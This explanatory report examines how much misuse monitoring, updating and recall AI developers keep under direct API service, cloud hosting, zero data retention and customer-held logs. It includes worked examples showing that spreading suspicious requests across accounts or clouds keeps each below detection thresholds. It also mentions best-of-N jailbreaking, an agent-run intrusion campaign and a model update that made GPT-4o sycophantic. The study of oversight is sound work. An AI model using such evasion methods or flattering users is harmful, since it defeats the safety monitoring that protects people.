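# How Much Developer Oversight Survives Resale, On-Premises Deployment and Third-Party Hosting

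## What does a developer control when it serves a model itself, and what can it lose?

Developer oversight of an AI model is the ability of the company that trained it to see how people use it, change it after release and withdraw it. How much of that ability the company keeps depends on how the model reaches users. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, serve their models directly to customers over the internet. Developers also sell through resellers, let cloud companies run their models, place machines in customers' buildings and, in some cases, publish a model for anyone to download. Customers can often get the same model by several of these routes.

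A model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which it learned in training. Anyone who can read and copy the weights can run the model without the developer. Running a trained model to answer a request is called inference, and for the strongest models it takes a great deal of specialised hardware. Most business customers use an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send prompts to the model and receive outputs without handling the weights or the hardware. Every request comes through an account, which ties it to a paying customer. Separate programs called safety classifiers score prompts or outputs for signs of misuse. The company running the service may keep the prompts, outputs and scores in logs for a while.

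Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) argues that a company that lets people use a model without handing it over keeps control over their use that it could not get just by choosing what information to publish. One objection is that structured access concentrates power in technology companies. Shevlane replied that developers could hand access decisions to other bodies, or that governments could regulate them.

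How much oversight is possible in a deployment depends on who holds the weights, who runs the machines, who holds the logs, and who knows the customer.

Control of the weights matters most, because a developer cannot take back a copy. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), a developer that hosts a model can monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. Once somebody downloads the weights, the developer can do none of these things for that copy. Toh and Jain argue for keeping the strongest models off public download, but this point does not depend on their proposal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes the release of open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, as irreversible.

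The company that runs the machines decides which version of the model answers, which classifiers screen requests, and whether the model answers at all. The company that holds the logs can compare last week's requests with today's. If a company also knows the customer, it can recognise that two accounts belong to the same person, send a warning, and enforce a ban. Different companies may run the machines, hold the logs and know the customer. Even a developer that owns the weights, runs the machines and signs the contract with the customer may keep no logs.

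### Monitoring, update and recall

Monitoring means detecting misuse or faults from prompts, outputs and account activity. An update replaces a model version or changes the safeguards around it. A recall makes a released model stop working for those who have it.

Each of these tasks depends on different resources. Whoever runs the machines can have a classifier score each request as it passes through. Comparing requests over days requires logs, and keeping a banned person from returning under a new name requires knowing who the customer is. Updating a model requires control of the machines it runs on. Recalling it requires control of every machine with a usable copy of the weights, so one usable copy elsewhere would defeat the recall.

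O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, worked out what a developer might do after monitoring turns up a problem. Borrowing from incident response in cybersecurity, they sorted the measures into five groups:

- restrictions on particular users
- limits on how often people can use the model
- restrictions on its capabilities or features
- bans on certain uses
- shutdown

The range gives a developer options between doing nothing and cutting everyone off. For example, it can throttle all customers except an approved list of hospitals or energy companies. But O'Brien and colleagues limited their scheme to models behind an API or a similar interface, where the developer or another upstream party controls access. They considered such restrictions largely unenforceable for openly released models.

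### Direct service as the baseline

A developer that serves its own model has all four holdings by default. OpenAI and Anthropic publish enough about their services for an outsider to follow what happens to a request.

A developer that serves a model itself can start by checking who its customers are. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may ask for proof of identity before giving access to certain models or features. A business may have to supply its registered name, address and official documents. An individual needs a physical government-issued ID and sometimes a selfie, and can verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder for a banned user to start again.

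Classifiers then score the traffic. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that the company can run several at once, each tuned to one kind of harm, and that together they have to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. If a classifier flags a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to the model's prompt to steer the answer, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the answer altogether. Investigators also look for patterns across requests. Software summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together, which can reveal an influence operation at the account level even when each request looks harmless. The investigators also compare unusual account activity with outside reports of attacks.

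OpenAI sorts requests to its GPT-5 model by risk, according to its guide to safety checks. An organisation that repeatedly crosses a high threshold gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue for a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. The company can also hold back the start of an answer while it runs further checks.

Even when a developer serves a model itself, it may not know who is using the model. Many customers build their own products on the API, so one account may represent thousands of people. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that these customers attach a safety identifier to each request. This is a stable code for the end user, such as a scrambled version of an email address. It lets OpenAI block one user when it might otherwise block the whole organisation. OpenAI still doesn't learn the user's name, and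 it relies on the customer to stop a blocked user from opening another account.

A developer that serves a model itself can release and reverse updates quickly. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, in a way that made it flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company began rolling the change back on 28 April. Users did not have to install anything. The episode is evidence of a fast remedy, but it reflects poorly on the earlier tests, which did not keep the faulty version from reaching the public.

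Because the developer controls the machines, it can also withdraw a model. In its retirement schedule, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, at least three for specialised variants, and sometimes only two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster shutdown. On 11 June 2026, it announced that GPT-5 would shut down on 11 December. Versions that customers have fine-tuned, or trained further on their own examples, shut down with the underlying model. A shutdown closes the standard API, but some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity and keep using the model.

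A developer that can shut down its model may be reluctant to do so. O'Brien and colleagues point to two early withdrawals, Microsoft's chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta's science model Galactica after three days. Neither had been available long enough for many customers to depend on it. They worried that developers would become less willing to shut down a model that runs inside thousands of other products, because doing so can break those products and send their makers to a competitor.

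### Zero data retention

Of the four things a developer controls when it serves a model itself, logs are the only one it routinely gives up while keeping the rest. According to its current data documentation, OpenAI generates abuse monitoring logs for API use by default, and these may contain prompts, responses and data derived from them, such as classifier outputs. OpenAI keeps the logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. It lists no such retention for audio transcription, audio translation or its moderation tool.

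Customers can apply for an exemption. Under zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI does not store prompts and outputs after answering a request, with narrow exceptions. It approves customers for ZDR in advance and attaches further conditions. It also offers a milder setting, Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps customer content out of the abuse logs but lets product features store what they need. Neither setting leaves prompts or outputs in the abuse logs for someone looking for misuse to read. Customers on either setting become responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's policies, so they take on part of the monitoring.

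Zero data retention (ZDR) has exceptions. OpenAI scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material, and if its classifier detects a possible case, the company keeps the image for manual review even under ZDR. Some functions, including file storage and batch processing, retain customer data regardless of the setting. OpenAI also reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for ZDR for particular customers, with advance written notice. One form of this, Safety Retention, is reserved for investigating or preventing severe risks and allows OpenAI to store content that its classifiers flag and have people read it.

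Anthropic's exceptions are broader. Its *API and data retention* states that the company may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years despite a ZDR agreement. Anthropic also retains its safety classifiers' results for ZDR customers to enforce its usage policy.

Zero data retention (ZDR) weakens monitoring even when the developer serves the customer directly. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may suspend access for any customer whose suspicious activity passes a threshold. For ZDR customers, it can also block individual requests, sometimes partway through an answer. A developer that cannot review past activity has to make more decisions while requests are running, with less information. OpenAI accepts that its checks will occasionally flag legitimate security work.

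OpenAI and Anthropic agree that a developer that retains no data can miss misuse that is visible only across several interactions. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing ZDR-compatible systems evaluate each interaction individually. Its examples of serious risks that this can miss are people who probe the safeguards repeatedly, coordinate across accounts or pass off a threat as routine research. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the more specific case of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through, and each variation viewed alone looks like any other refused request.

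On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30 days of data retention for its strongest models, on every platform that offers them. Its staff cannot read the stored conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled path, for example after an automated flag, and the system records every access. OpenAI continued to offer zero data retention (ZDR) for its most advanced models and announced a new technique to make that safe. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) focuses on this contrast. Anthropic has since softened its rule for eligible customers, and both companies now offer arrangements in which the customer keeps the logs and the developer's automated systems search them.

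Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that analysing each interaction separately and then discarding it is not enough against the most sophisticated misuse. Neither developer's announcement gives measured detection rates with and without stored logs, but simple arithmetic can show why the difference might be large.

### A hypothetical example: ten suspicious requests

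Suppose that one user in 10,000 is malicious. Suppose also that a classifier marks some requests as suspicious, and that any such request is three times likelier to come from a given malicious user than from a given ordinary one. Before any request arrives, the odds that a user is malicious are 1 to 9,999. By Bayes' rule, each suspicious request multiplies those odds by three, so that after *n* requests known to come from the same user:

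odds of malice = 3ⁿ to 9,999

| What the developer can link together | Odds | Probability that the user is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| One request | 3 to 9,999 | about 0.03% |
| Two requests on one account | 9 to 9,999 | about 0.09% |
| Five requests | 243 to 9,999 | about 2.4% |
| Eight requests | 6,561 to 9,999 | about 40% |
| Ten requests | 59,049 to 9,999 | about 86% |

The developer can do very little after a single suspicious request. If it banned everyone who made such a request, it would ban more than 3,000 ordinary users for each malicious one. Ten linked requests raise the probability that a user is malicious to about 86%, which is high enough to justify an investigation. Roughly one in seven users at that level would still be innocent, which is a good reason to have a person read the stored prompts before the developer closes an account.

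If the attacker spreads the same ten suspicious requests over five unlinked accounts, two on each, every account stays near 0.09% and none stands out.

The calculation assumes that requests are independent, meaning that if we already know whether a user is malicious, one suspicious request doesn't change the chance of another. This is not true of real traffic. A legitimate security researcher may send suspicious requests all day, so ten of them are much weaker evidence than ten independent requests would be, and the 86% figure is far too high for such users. Dependence can also help the investigator, because few ordinary users would send hundreds of near-copies of one forbidden prompt.

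In this example, how much oversight a developer loses under ZDR depends on which records remain after deletion. A developer that keeps classifier results, as Anthropic does, can still count the flags on one account and may be able to do most of what the table lists. But once the text is deleted, it cannot run an improved classifier on old requests or notice that five accounts sent versions of the same prompt, and a reviewer has nothing to read unless an exception applies. ZDR therefore most helps an attacker who spreads the work thinly and keeps each request below the threshold for a flag.

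### Routes out of direct service

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) arranges access to models along a spectrum, from applications that people can only use as they are, through APIs and fine-tuning, to weights that anyone can download. Models leave direct service by these routes:

- **Cloud hosting.** A cloud company offers the model to its own customers, sometimes on machines that its own staff run.
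- **Resale.** A reseller passes its customers' requests to a model that someone else serves.
- **Fine-tuning.** A customer trains the model further through a service that the developer or a host provides.
- **Sealed deployment.** The model runs on the customer's premises, on hardware designed to keep the weights unreadable to the machine's owner.
- **Licensed weights.** A customer or host receives weights that it can read and runs the model itself.
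- **Open-weight release.** The developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, usually under a licence.

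## Who watches for misuse when a cloud company hosts the model?

Businesses often buy AI models through the cloud company that already stores their data and bills them. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells models from several developers on Amazon Bedrock, Google on its Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI), and Microsoft on Microsoft Foundry. In some cases the developer delivers its model to the cloud company, which runs it on its own machines with its own staff. In others the cloud company handles only sign-in and billing, and the developer runs the model much as it does for direct customers.

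| Service | Who runs inference | Who reviews flagged prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS |
| Claude Fable on Google's Agent Platform | Google | Google, with automated tools from the developer |
| OpenAI models on Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Claude models on Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic |

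The difference matters most for the Claude models subject to Anthropic's 30-day retention rule. The first were Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share one underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology, and is generally available, while Mythos is open only to approved partners. Anthropic calls models at this level "Mythos-class" and designates them as Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six, most recently Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. The rule is the same on every platform, but cloud platforms differ in who keeps the data and who may read it.

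### Amazon Bedrock

AWS does not give developers access to the running copies of their models on Bedrock. In each region where Bedrock operates, AWS maintains one "model deployment account" per developer. According to AWS's *Data protection*, after the developer delivers its model, Bedrock copies the developer's inference and training software into that account. The Bedrock team controls the account and the developer cannot enter it, so the developer cannot see Bedrock's logs or any customer's prompts and outputs.

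Before Fable 5, nobody at AWS read the prompts either. An earlier version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described the monitoring as fully automated. Classifiers scored prompts and outputs, and AWS used the scores to look for recurring violations without storing the text. AWS also reserved the right to give developers anonymised figures from the classifiers. A developer might learn from these figures that misuse of its model was rising on Bedrock, but not who was responsible or what they had asked.

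The 30-day rule required storage, so customers needed a way to consent to it. Bedrock has four retention modes, ordered from the least permissive to the most:

none < default < aws_review < provider_data_share

- Under `none`, AWS writes no prompts or outputs to durable storage and shares none with the developer.
- Under `default`, the model's own retention policy applies. AWS may keep data to detect abuse, but the developer does not receive it.
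- Under `aws_review`, AWS may keep prompts and outputs, and its staff may read them inside AWS's own systems.
- `provider_data_share` originally allowed AWS to pass the data to the developer. AWS now treats it as a legacy setting and shares nothing under it.

A customer's retention mode sets the most data AWS may keep, but how much it keeps depends on the model. AWS's *Data retention* gives the example of Claude Opus 4.8, which permits `none`, so AWS keeps none of its traffic even if the customer has chosen `aws_review`. Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 all require `aws_review` or higher.

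Suppose a hospital has set the retention mode on its AWS account to `none`, and a programmer there calls Claude Fable 5. Bedrock uses the account's setting only if the programmer's project doesn't have one. Because `none` is below what Fable 5 requires, Bedrock blocks the request and returns an error. On one of Bedrock's two endpoints (the addresses to which software sends requests), the catalogue also lists the model as unavailable because of the retention mode. The result would be the same under `default`.

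To use Fable 5, the hospital itself has to raise the mode, which it can do for a single project while leaving the rest of the account at `none`. Its administrators can also forbid every mode except `none` across the whole organisation. A customer can therefore always refuse retention on Bedrock, but if it does, it can't use the strongest Claude models without an exemption.

### How Bedrock's rule changed during 2026

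AWS told customers on 9 June that, at launch, they had to opt into the most permissive mode, `provider_data_share`, before calling Fable 5. It also told them that Anthropic required 30 days' retention and human review, and that their data would leave AWS's "data and security boundary".

Many customers had chosen Bedrock because model developers never saw their data. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reported that this guarantee had got Bedrock through procurement and legal reviews. Chris Farris, a researcher at the cloud security firm Securosis, argued that AWS had given up its neutral position between customers and developers. One commenter handled health records under a contract with AWS but had no equivalent contract with Anthropic. A German user called the terms a deal breaker. These individual complaints do not show how many customers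 stayed away, but at least one large company also objected. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* reported that Microsoft had limited its own employees' use of the model because of the retention rule.

The launch terms applied for three days before AWS withdrew both models at Anthropic's request, because of a US export control directive. When Fable 5.1 reached Bedrock at the start of September, AWS instead required `aws_review`, assigned the human review to Amazon personnel, and told customers that the model did not require sharing with its developer. By November, AWS's documentation applied this arrangement to all three Fable versions. In it, AWS also told customers who had chosen `provider_data_share` in June that they could leave the setting alone, because AWS does not support sharing content with developers "today".

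The timing of the change is harder to establish. Anthropic had already told Bedrock customers, in a version of its retention article from before Fable 5.1, that retained data would stay in AWS. Either the companies changed the arrangement during the summer, or their documents were inconsistent from the start. It is also unclear whether AWS passed any prompts to Anthropic during the three days in June.

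Anthropic still requires somebody to store and review the traffic, but it no longer does the reviewing on Bedrock. Under the current version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all Fable traffic for up to 30 days and runs automated checks on the stored text. Its staff may read what these checks flag. AWS's retention page is broader, allowing review "on any request". Customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a programme under which customers will keep the logs themselves, are exempt until 31 December 2026.

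For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, and only for automated analysis. This monitoring is much weaker against an attacker who works slowly, because if no single request triggers the classifier, AWS has no record of the requests to search later.

If AWS detects a possible violation, it emails the customer to ask for an explanation. It can suspend access to one model or to all of Bedrock if the customer breaks the terms or does not reply. Its published procedure includes no step for telling the model's developer. The current page no longer includes the passage about anonymised figures, so it is unclear whether developers still receive even those.

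Some of Anthropic's safeguards work on Bedrock without Anthropic monitoring requests. At launch, the less capable Opus 4.8 answered harmful prompts sent to Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or health, and AWS set Bedrock's prices to reflect this. But Anthropic required retention in order to investigate patterns across requests, and that investigation now depends on AWS.

### Google's Agent Platform

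Google also runs partners' models on its own machines. An archived version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* lists Google's platform, under its old name, alongside Bedrock as a service that the cloud company hosts and manages. Anthropic has no access to customers' prompts or outputs there, except for Covered Models.

Google ordinarily logs prompts only after a classifier detects suspicious activity, but it logs everything from the start for models it designates "Advanced AI". The comparison below comes from Google Cloud's current page on abuse monitoring.

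| | Ordinary monitoring | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| What Google logs | Prompts, if suspicious activity needs investigation | All prompts and responses |
| Longest storage | 90 days | 30 days |
| Who supplies the automated tools | Google | Google and the developer |
| Who may assess flagged prompts | Authorised Google employees | Authorised Google employees |
| Who is exempt | Customers with a Cloud Master Agreement, by default | Projects approved for zero data retention (ZDR), with the developer's consent |

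The page now describes the ordinary process as the one for Google's own models. An earlier version applied it to Google's generative AI services in general. Claude Opus in normal use is outside the Advanced AI rules. The page does not confirm that the ordinary process covers it, but it probably does, because Google uses the monitoring described there to enforce Anthropic's terms.

The Advanced AI category includes every version of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna model families. It also includes recent Opus and Sonnet models when customers use them in Anthropic's programme for verified cybersecurity work.

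Customers accept the stricter monitoring separately for each project. Before a project can use an Advanced AI model, a person with authority to bind the organisation must agree to Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* in Google's console. By agreeing, the customer instructs Google to store prompts and outputs outside the customer's account, whatever the customer chose earlier. Automated tools may then examine the data, and authorised staff may read it where necessary. A company that does not want this can deny its employees the permission to accept the addendum.

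In either process, Google may ask the customer to explain flagged prompts. It may suspend or end the customer's access if the behaviour continues, or if the abuse is severe.

The addendum limits the monitoring to safe and compliant use "in relation to the Relevant Project". Google may combine data for that purpose, but the wording does not make clear whether an investigator who suspected a customer of dividing an attack among three projects could read the data from all three together.

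The developer's documented role on Google's platform has grown. The earlier version of the Google Cloud page named only Google as running the automated investigation of Advanced AI logs. The current version also names "Model Providers". Google does not explain what data the providers' tools can access, where the tools run or what results they send back.

Google's page also still says that customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 must enable data sharing with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. That conflicts with Anthropic's current article, which is newer, covers Fable 5.2, and says that data retained on Google's platform stays in Google's cloud. For Bedrock, AWS and Anthropic now both say that Anthropic receives no content.

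The sentence on Google's page may be a leftover from June. It also appeared in the earlier version, and it mentions neither Fable 5.1 nor Fable 5.2, although the rest of the page covers all versions. Alternatively, Anthropic's tools may examine the logs inside Google's cloud, which would give Anthropic access without the data leaving. This would fit the new reference to model providers, but neither company describes such an arrangement. It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic can read Fable prompts on Google's platform.

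### Microsoft Foundry

OpenAI's models on Foundry are among what Microsoft calls Azure Direct Models. Microsoft runs them in its own cloud, Azure, and they do not connect to any service OpenAI operates. Microsoft states that prompts and outputs are not available to OpenAI.

Microsoft's monitoring begins with classifiers that rate the harmfulness of prompts and outputs. Other software then checks how often harmful content appears in a customer's use, how severe it is, and whether repeated behaviour, such as a series of jailbreak attempts, suggests intent. By default, an AI model reviews a sample of the flagged material without storing it. If the automated review is unavailable or its confidence is too low, a Microsoft employee may read the material. The employee needs a manager's approval and, for deployments in the European Economic Area, must be located there.

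When Microsoft confirms abuse, it emails the customer. Most customers get a chance to explain or fix the problem first, but severe or repeated abuse can lead to suspension.

Customers with sensitive data can apply for modified abuse monitoring, which ends the storage and the human review. Microsoft limits this option to customers who have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme, and may set stricter criteria for some advanced models. Automated review can continue as requests pass through. Microsoft acknowledges that detection may be less accurate without human review. If the automated checks suggest severe abuse, Microsoft may ask the customer to turn human review back on to avoid losing access.

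Anthropic itself runs Claude on Microsoft Foundry, while Microsoft supplies the endpoint and the billing. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, customers can choose between two hosting options for some models. "Hosted on Azure" runs Anthropic's service on Azure machines, and "Hosted on Anthropic" runs it on Anthropic's own. With the Azure option, content that Anthropic's safety systems flag stays on Azure for Anthropic to review, but classifier scores, identifiers and usage data go to Anthropic's systems outside Azure.

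Fable and Mythos are available only on Anthropic's infrastructure. A customer that has zero data retention (ZDR) for its other Claude models must open a separate Azure subscription to use them. Anthropic can also identify its customers because Microsoft gives it their contact information and usage volume, under terms that predate the Azure option. Since Anthropic operates the service, it can stop serving a customer without waiting for Microsoft.

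Some customers dislike this arrangement because Anthropic operates the model, which is also what helps it detect misuse. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) quotes a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, does not allow Claude through Foundry because of how it handles data. Another practitioner found OpenAI's models much easier to get approved in German companies because Microsoft operates them. Part of the complaint was that Foundry had no European data zone for Claude, but adding one would still leave Anthropic as the operator.

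### Claude Platform on AWS

A customer can also buy Claude from AWS without AWS running it. Claude Platform on AWS became generally available on 11 May 2026. In its launch notice, AWS (2026) described the service as "operated by Anthropic", with customer data processed outside the AWS security boundary. AWS provides sign-in, access controls and billing.

Anthropic has nearly the same oversight of customers on the Claude Platform on AWS as of those who buy from it directly. Anthropic sets the rate limits, whereas AWS is responsible for them on Bedrock. Customers configure data retention for each workspace, as they do on Anthropic's own API, and Anthropic handles the retained data under the same controls as it does there. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* recommends Bedrock to companies that need AWS alone to process their data.

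Two customers can thus both pay AWS for Fable 5.2 but have different companies watching for misuse. If both probe the model's safeguards for a week, Anthropic can examine the Claude Platform customer's record, but only AWS can examine the Bedrock customer's.

### What a reviewer in one cloud misses

An attacker can open accounts with several clouds. In the earlier hypothetical example, each suspicious request tripled the odds of malice, and ten on one account raised the probability to about 86%. Suppose that the attacker now sends four of the ten requests to Claude on Bedrock, three to Claude on Google's platform and three to Claude on Foundry, and that each reviewer sees only the requests on its own service:

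| Reviewer | Requests it can link | Odds of malice | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 4 | 81 to 9,999 | about 0.8% |
| Google | 3 | 27 to 9,999 | about 0.3% |
| Anthropic | 3 | 27 to 9,999 | about 0.3% |
| All three together | 10 | 59,049 to 9,999 | about 86% |

None of the three would have a good reason to investigate. They could calculate the combined figure without sharing any prompts, by multiplying 81 × 27 × 27 to get 59,049. Counts of suspicious requests would be enough if the reviewers also knew that the three accounts belonged to one customer. Anonymised figures of the kind AWS once reserved the right to share would not help, because they leave out the customer's identity. Somebody would still have to compare the text of the requests, or fingerprints made from it, to notice that all ten were versions of one prompt.

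Anthropic runs the model on its own API, Claude Platform on AWS and Foundry, so it can compare accounts across these services as far as retention settings permit. It cannot include Bedrock accounts, and may not be able to include Google's. OpenAI cannot see prompts to its models on either Bedrock or Foundry.

Suspensions have the same limits. A customer that AWS bans from Bedrock may try again with Google or go to Anthropic directly. AWS, Google and Microsoft do not mention in their monitoring documents that they tell developers, or one another, about customers they suspend, though they may share this information under private agreements.

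A developer that cannot read the traffic also loses examples it could use to improve its safeguards. If somebody discovers a new jailbreak on Bedrock, the prompts stay with AWS. AWS can suspend that customer, but Anthropic would need to learn how the attack worked before it could train its classifiers against it. Until then, the same jailbreak might work on every other platform.

A cloud company has an advantage over a developer in that it can see a customer use models from competing developers. An attacker might ask Claude to find a flaw in a program and then ask an OpenAI model to write code that exploits it. Each developer would see only half of the work, which could pass for ordinary security research. A cloud company that hosts both models could connect the two requests. Google is better placed to do this than AWS because it logs all traffic to both Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra,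 although its per-project rule may hinder it. On Bedrock, AWS would have the OpenAI request only if a classifier had flagged it.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how much the cloud companies use this advantage, because the companies' monitoring documents do not report how many flagged prompts their staff read, how many violations they confirm or how many customers they suspend. AWS's documents do not describe any way for Anthropic to check the human review it requires on Bedrock.

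## Can misuse be detected if the customer keeps the logs?

A customer's requests can be compared over time only if someone stores them. Until August 2026, the developer or the cloud company did this. OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing on 19 August, and Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September. Both let the customer store its own prompts and outputs, which software searches for misuse.

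Misuse can in principle be detected when the customer keeps the logs, because software can search text wherever it is stored. However, this arrangement changes who hears about a problem and who can act on it.

| | Private Safety Processing, with zero data retention (ZDR) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Who stores prompts and outputs | Customer | Customer, if it chooses to |
| Who controls the encryption keys | Customer | Customer, if it chooses to |
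| What the software reads | Related interactions | A rolling window of traffic |
| What the customer receives | The full alert | A report without prompts or outputs |
| What the developer receives | Category and severity of the alert | Unclear, apart from what the customer reports back |
| Who acts on an alert | OpenAI and the customer | The customer |

### The dispute over retention

Anthropic's 30-day data storage rule for its strongest models caused the most trouble for banks, hospitals, law firms and other companies with confidentiality duties. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers and found that they generally understood the security reasons for storing data, but that many could not use a model that required it. A company that lets a new supplier hold sensitive data may have to notify its own customers, amend its contracts and meet internal rules on storage and auditing.

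Many of these companies must also follow rules about who may read certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. Their own investigators already have the training and clearance to read it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* concluded that customers had objected only to who did the reviewing.

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example, quoted by Axios, that shows why developers argue for linking requests. Somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A security engineer might ask either question, but together they could be preparation for a break-in.

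Real attacks have also spanned several sessions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites an operation against about 50 organisations that Anthropic documented in September. An AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. This is good evidence for storing requests, but not for storing them for any particular period. Help Net Security pointed out that Anthropic argued for keeping data for a "meaningful" time without showing that it had to be 30 days.

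In a risk report that Axios quoted in August, Anthropic warned that the rule could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not adopt one too. OpenAI announced its alternative the following week. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) described Anthropic's September announcement as a retreat after pushback from enterprises.

Anthropic still requires 30 days of stored data for models such as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, but an eligible customer can now hold the data itself. Until the system for customer-held data was ready, Anthropic made a larger, temporary concession by giving eligible customers ordinary zero data retention (ZDR) on both models. Those customers could use its strongest generally available models without the stored text that it had called essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

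### Private Safety Processing

Suppose that a bank with ZDR uses an OpenAI model, and that someone at the bank asks Houze's two questions on different days. According to OpenAI, the system works like this:

1. The existing safety checks examine each request separately, as they do for any ZDR customer. Neither question triggers them.
2. The prompts and answers stay in encrypted storage that the bank controls.
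3. Automated software reads the related interactions together and identifies a possible attack.
4. The bank receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only its category and severity.
5. OpenAI decides whether to take action against the account. Its staff can't read the text, even though the software has flagged it.
6. The bank can investigate using its own records. If it wants to appeal, it can choose to send OpenAI the relevant text.

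OpenAI can therefore act without the bank's cooperation, but it has little evidence to act on. Some of the users it suspects will be innocent, as in the earlier calculation about linked requests. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI has to rely on the software's output unless the customer shares the text.

An honest customer has a good reason to share its logs, since that may be the quickest way to restore its access. But a law firm, for example, may be unable to show OpenAI a privileged document, even one that would clear the firm.

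The exception for images that may show child sexual abuse still applies, because the law requires OpenAI to report apparent abuse material.

### Private Retention and Safety Retention

If OpenAI withdraws ZDR from a particular customer, it has two fallbacks.

| Arrangement | What OpenAI may store | Who at OpenAI may read it |
|---|---|---|
| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Nothing; the customer stores the text | Nobody |
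| Private Retention | Prompts and outputs, in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure | Nobody, unless the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | Content that its classifiers flag | Reviewers |

Private Retention, which OpenAI used to call "Eyes Off", moves the logs to OpenAI but still relies on automated review. OpenAI's terms set no particular condition for imposing it, but OpenAI reserves Safety Retention for severe risks.

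Both fallbacks cover only three of the API's endpoints, including the two main ones for generating text. Healthcare customers that have signed OpenAI's addendum can still process patient data under either fallback.

The current terms for Private Retention specify only that the logs are encrypted, so it is unclear who holds the keys. Private Retention is probably the planned option that OpenAI described in August, in which OpenAI would store the content and the customer would control the keys, with no copy for OpenAI's staff.

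It is also unclear how much OpenAI stores. For one endpoint, OpenAI says it may retain flagged content and a sample of requests, under the same policy as its main endpoint. If it keeps nothing else, Private Retention would be poor at catching an attacker who spreads an attack over time, because most requests that seemed harmless when they arrived would be gone by the time a later one made them look suspicious.

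### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

If the same bank uses Claude through Anthropic's API, it can keep its prompts and outputs in its existing account with a cloud storage service such as Amazon S3. The bank can set the access policies and supply its own encryption key. Anthropic's software uses the key to read the data, but the key stays in the bank's key service. According to Anthropic, that service's audit log records every operation Anthropic performs with a customer's key.

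The software then looks for patterns in a rolling window of traffic. Anthropic says its targets include attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons capabilities and signs of stolen credentials. If the software finds something, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. Pogorelec reports that the bank's security team can collect the case from its storage or through an API and feed it into the system that handles its other security alerts.

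A Safety Case contains no prompts or outputs, so the team has to look up the conversations in the bank's records. According to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026), the team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic.

Customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review are separate options, and Anthropic does not charge for any of them. The bank pays its cloud company for storage and for moving data in and out. It can't submit new batch jobs or use Anthropic's hosted agents, and if it supplies its own key, it can't make the strongest models return answers in a fixed data format. The largest cost may be staff, since the bank now has to investigate the alerts itself.

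### What Anthropic itself receives

OpenAI states that it receives an alert's category and severity. Anthropic's announcement describes only flags that go directly to the customer, whose people "take it from there".

Anthropic runs the detection software on its own API, so its machines produce each flag before the bank receives it. Anthropic could easily record that a flag occurred. It already keeps its classifiers' results for customers with ordinary ZDR. If it also does this under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the two companies would differ much less than their announcements suggest.

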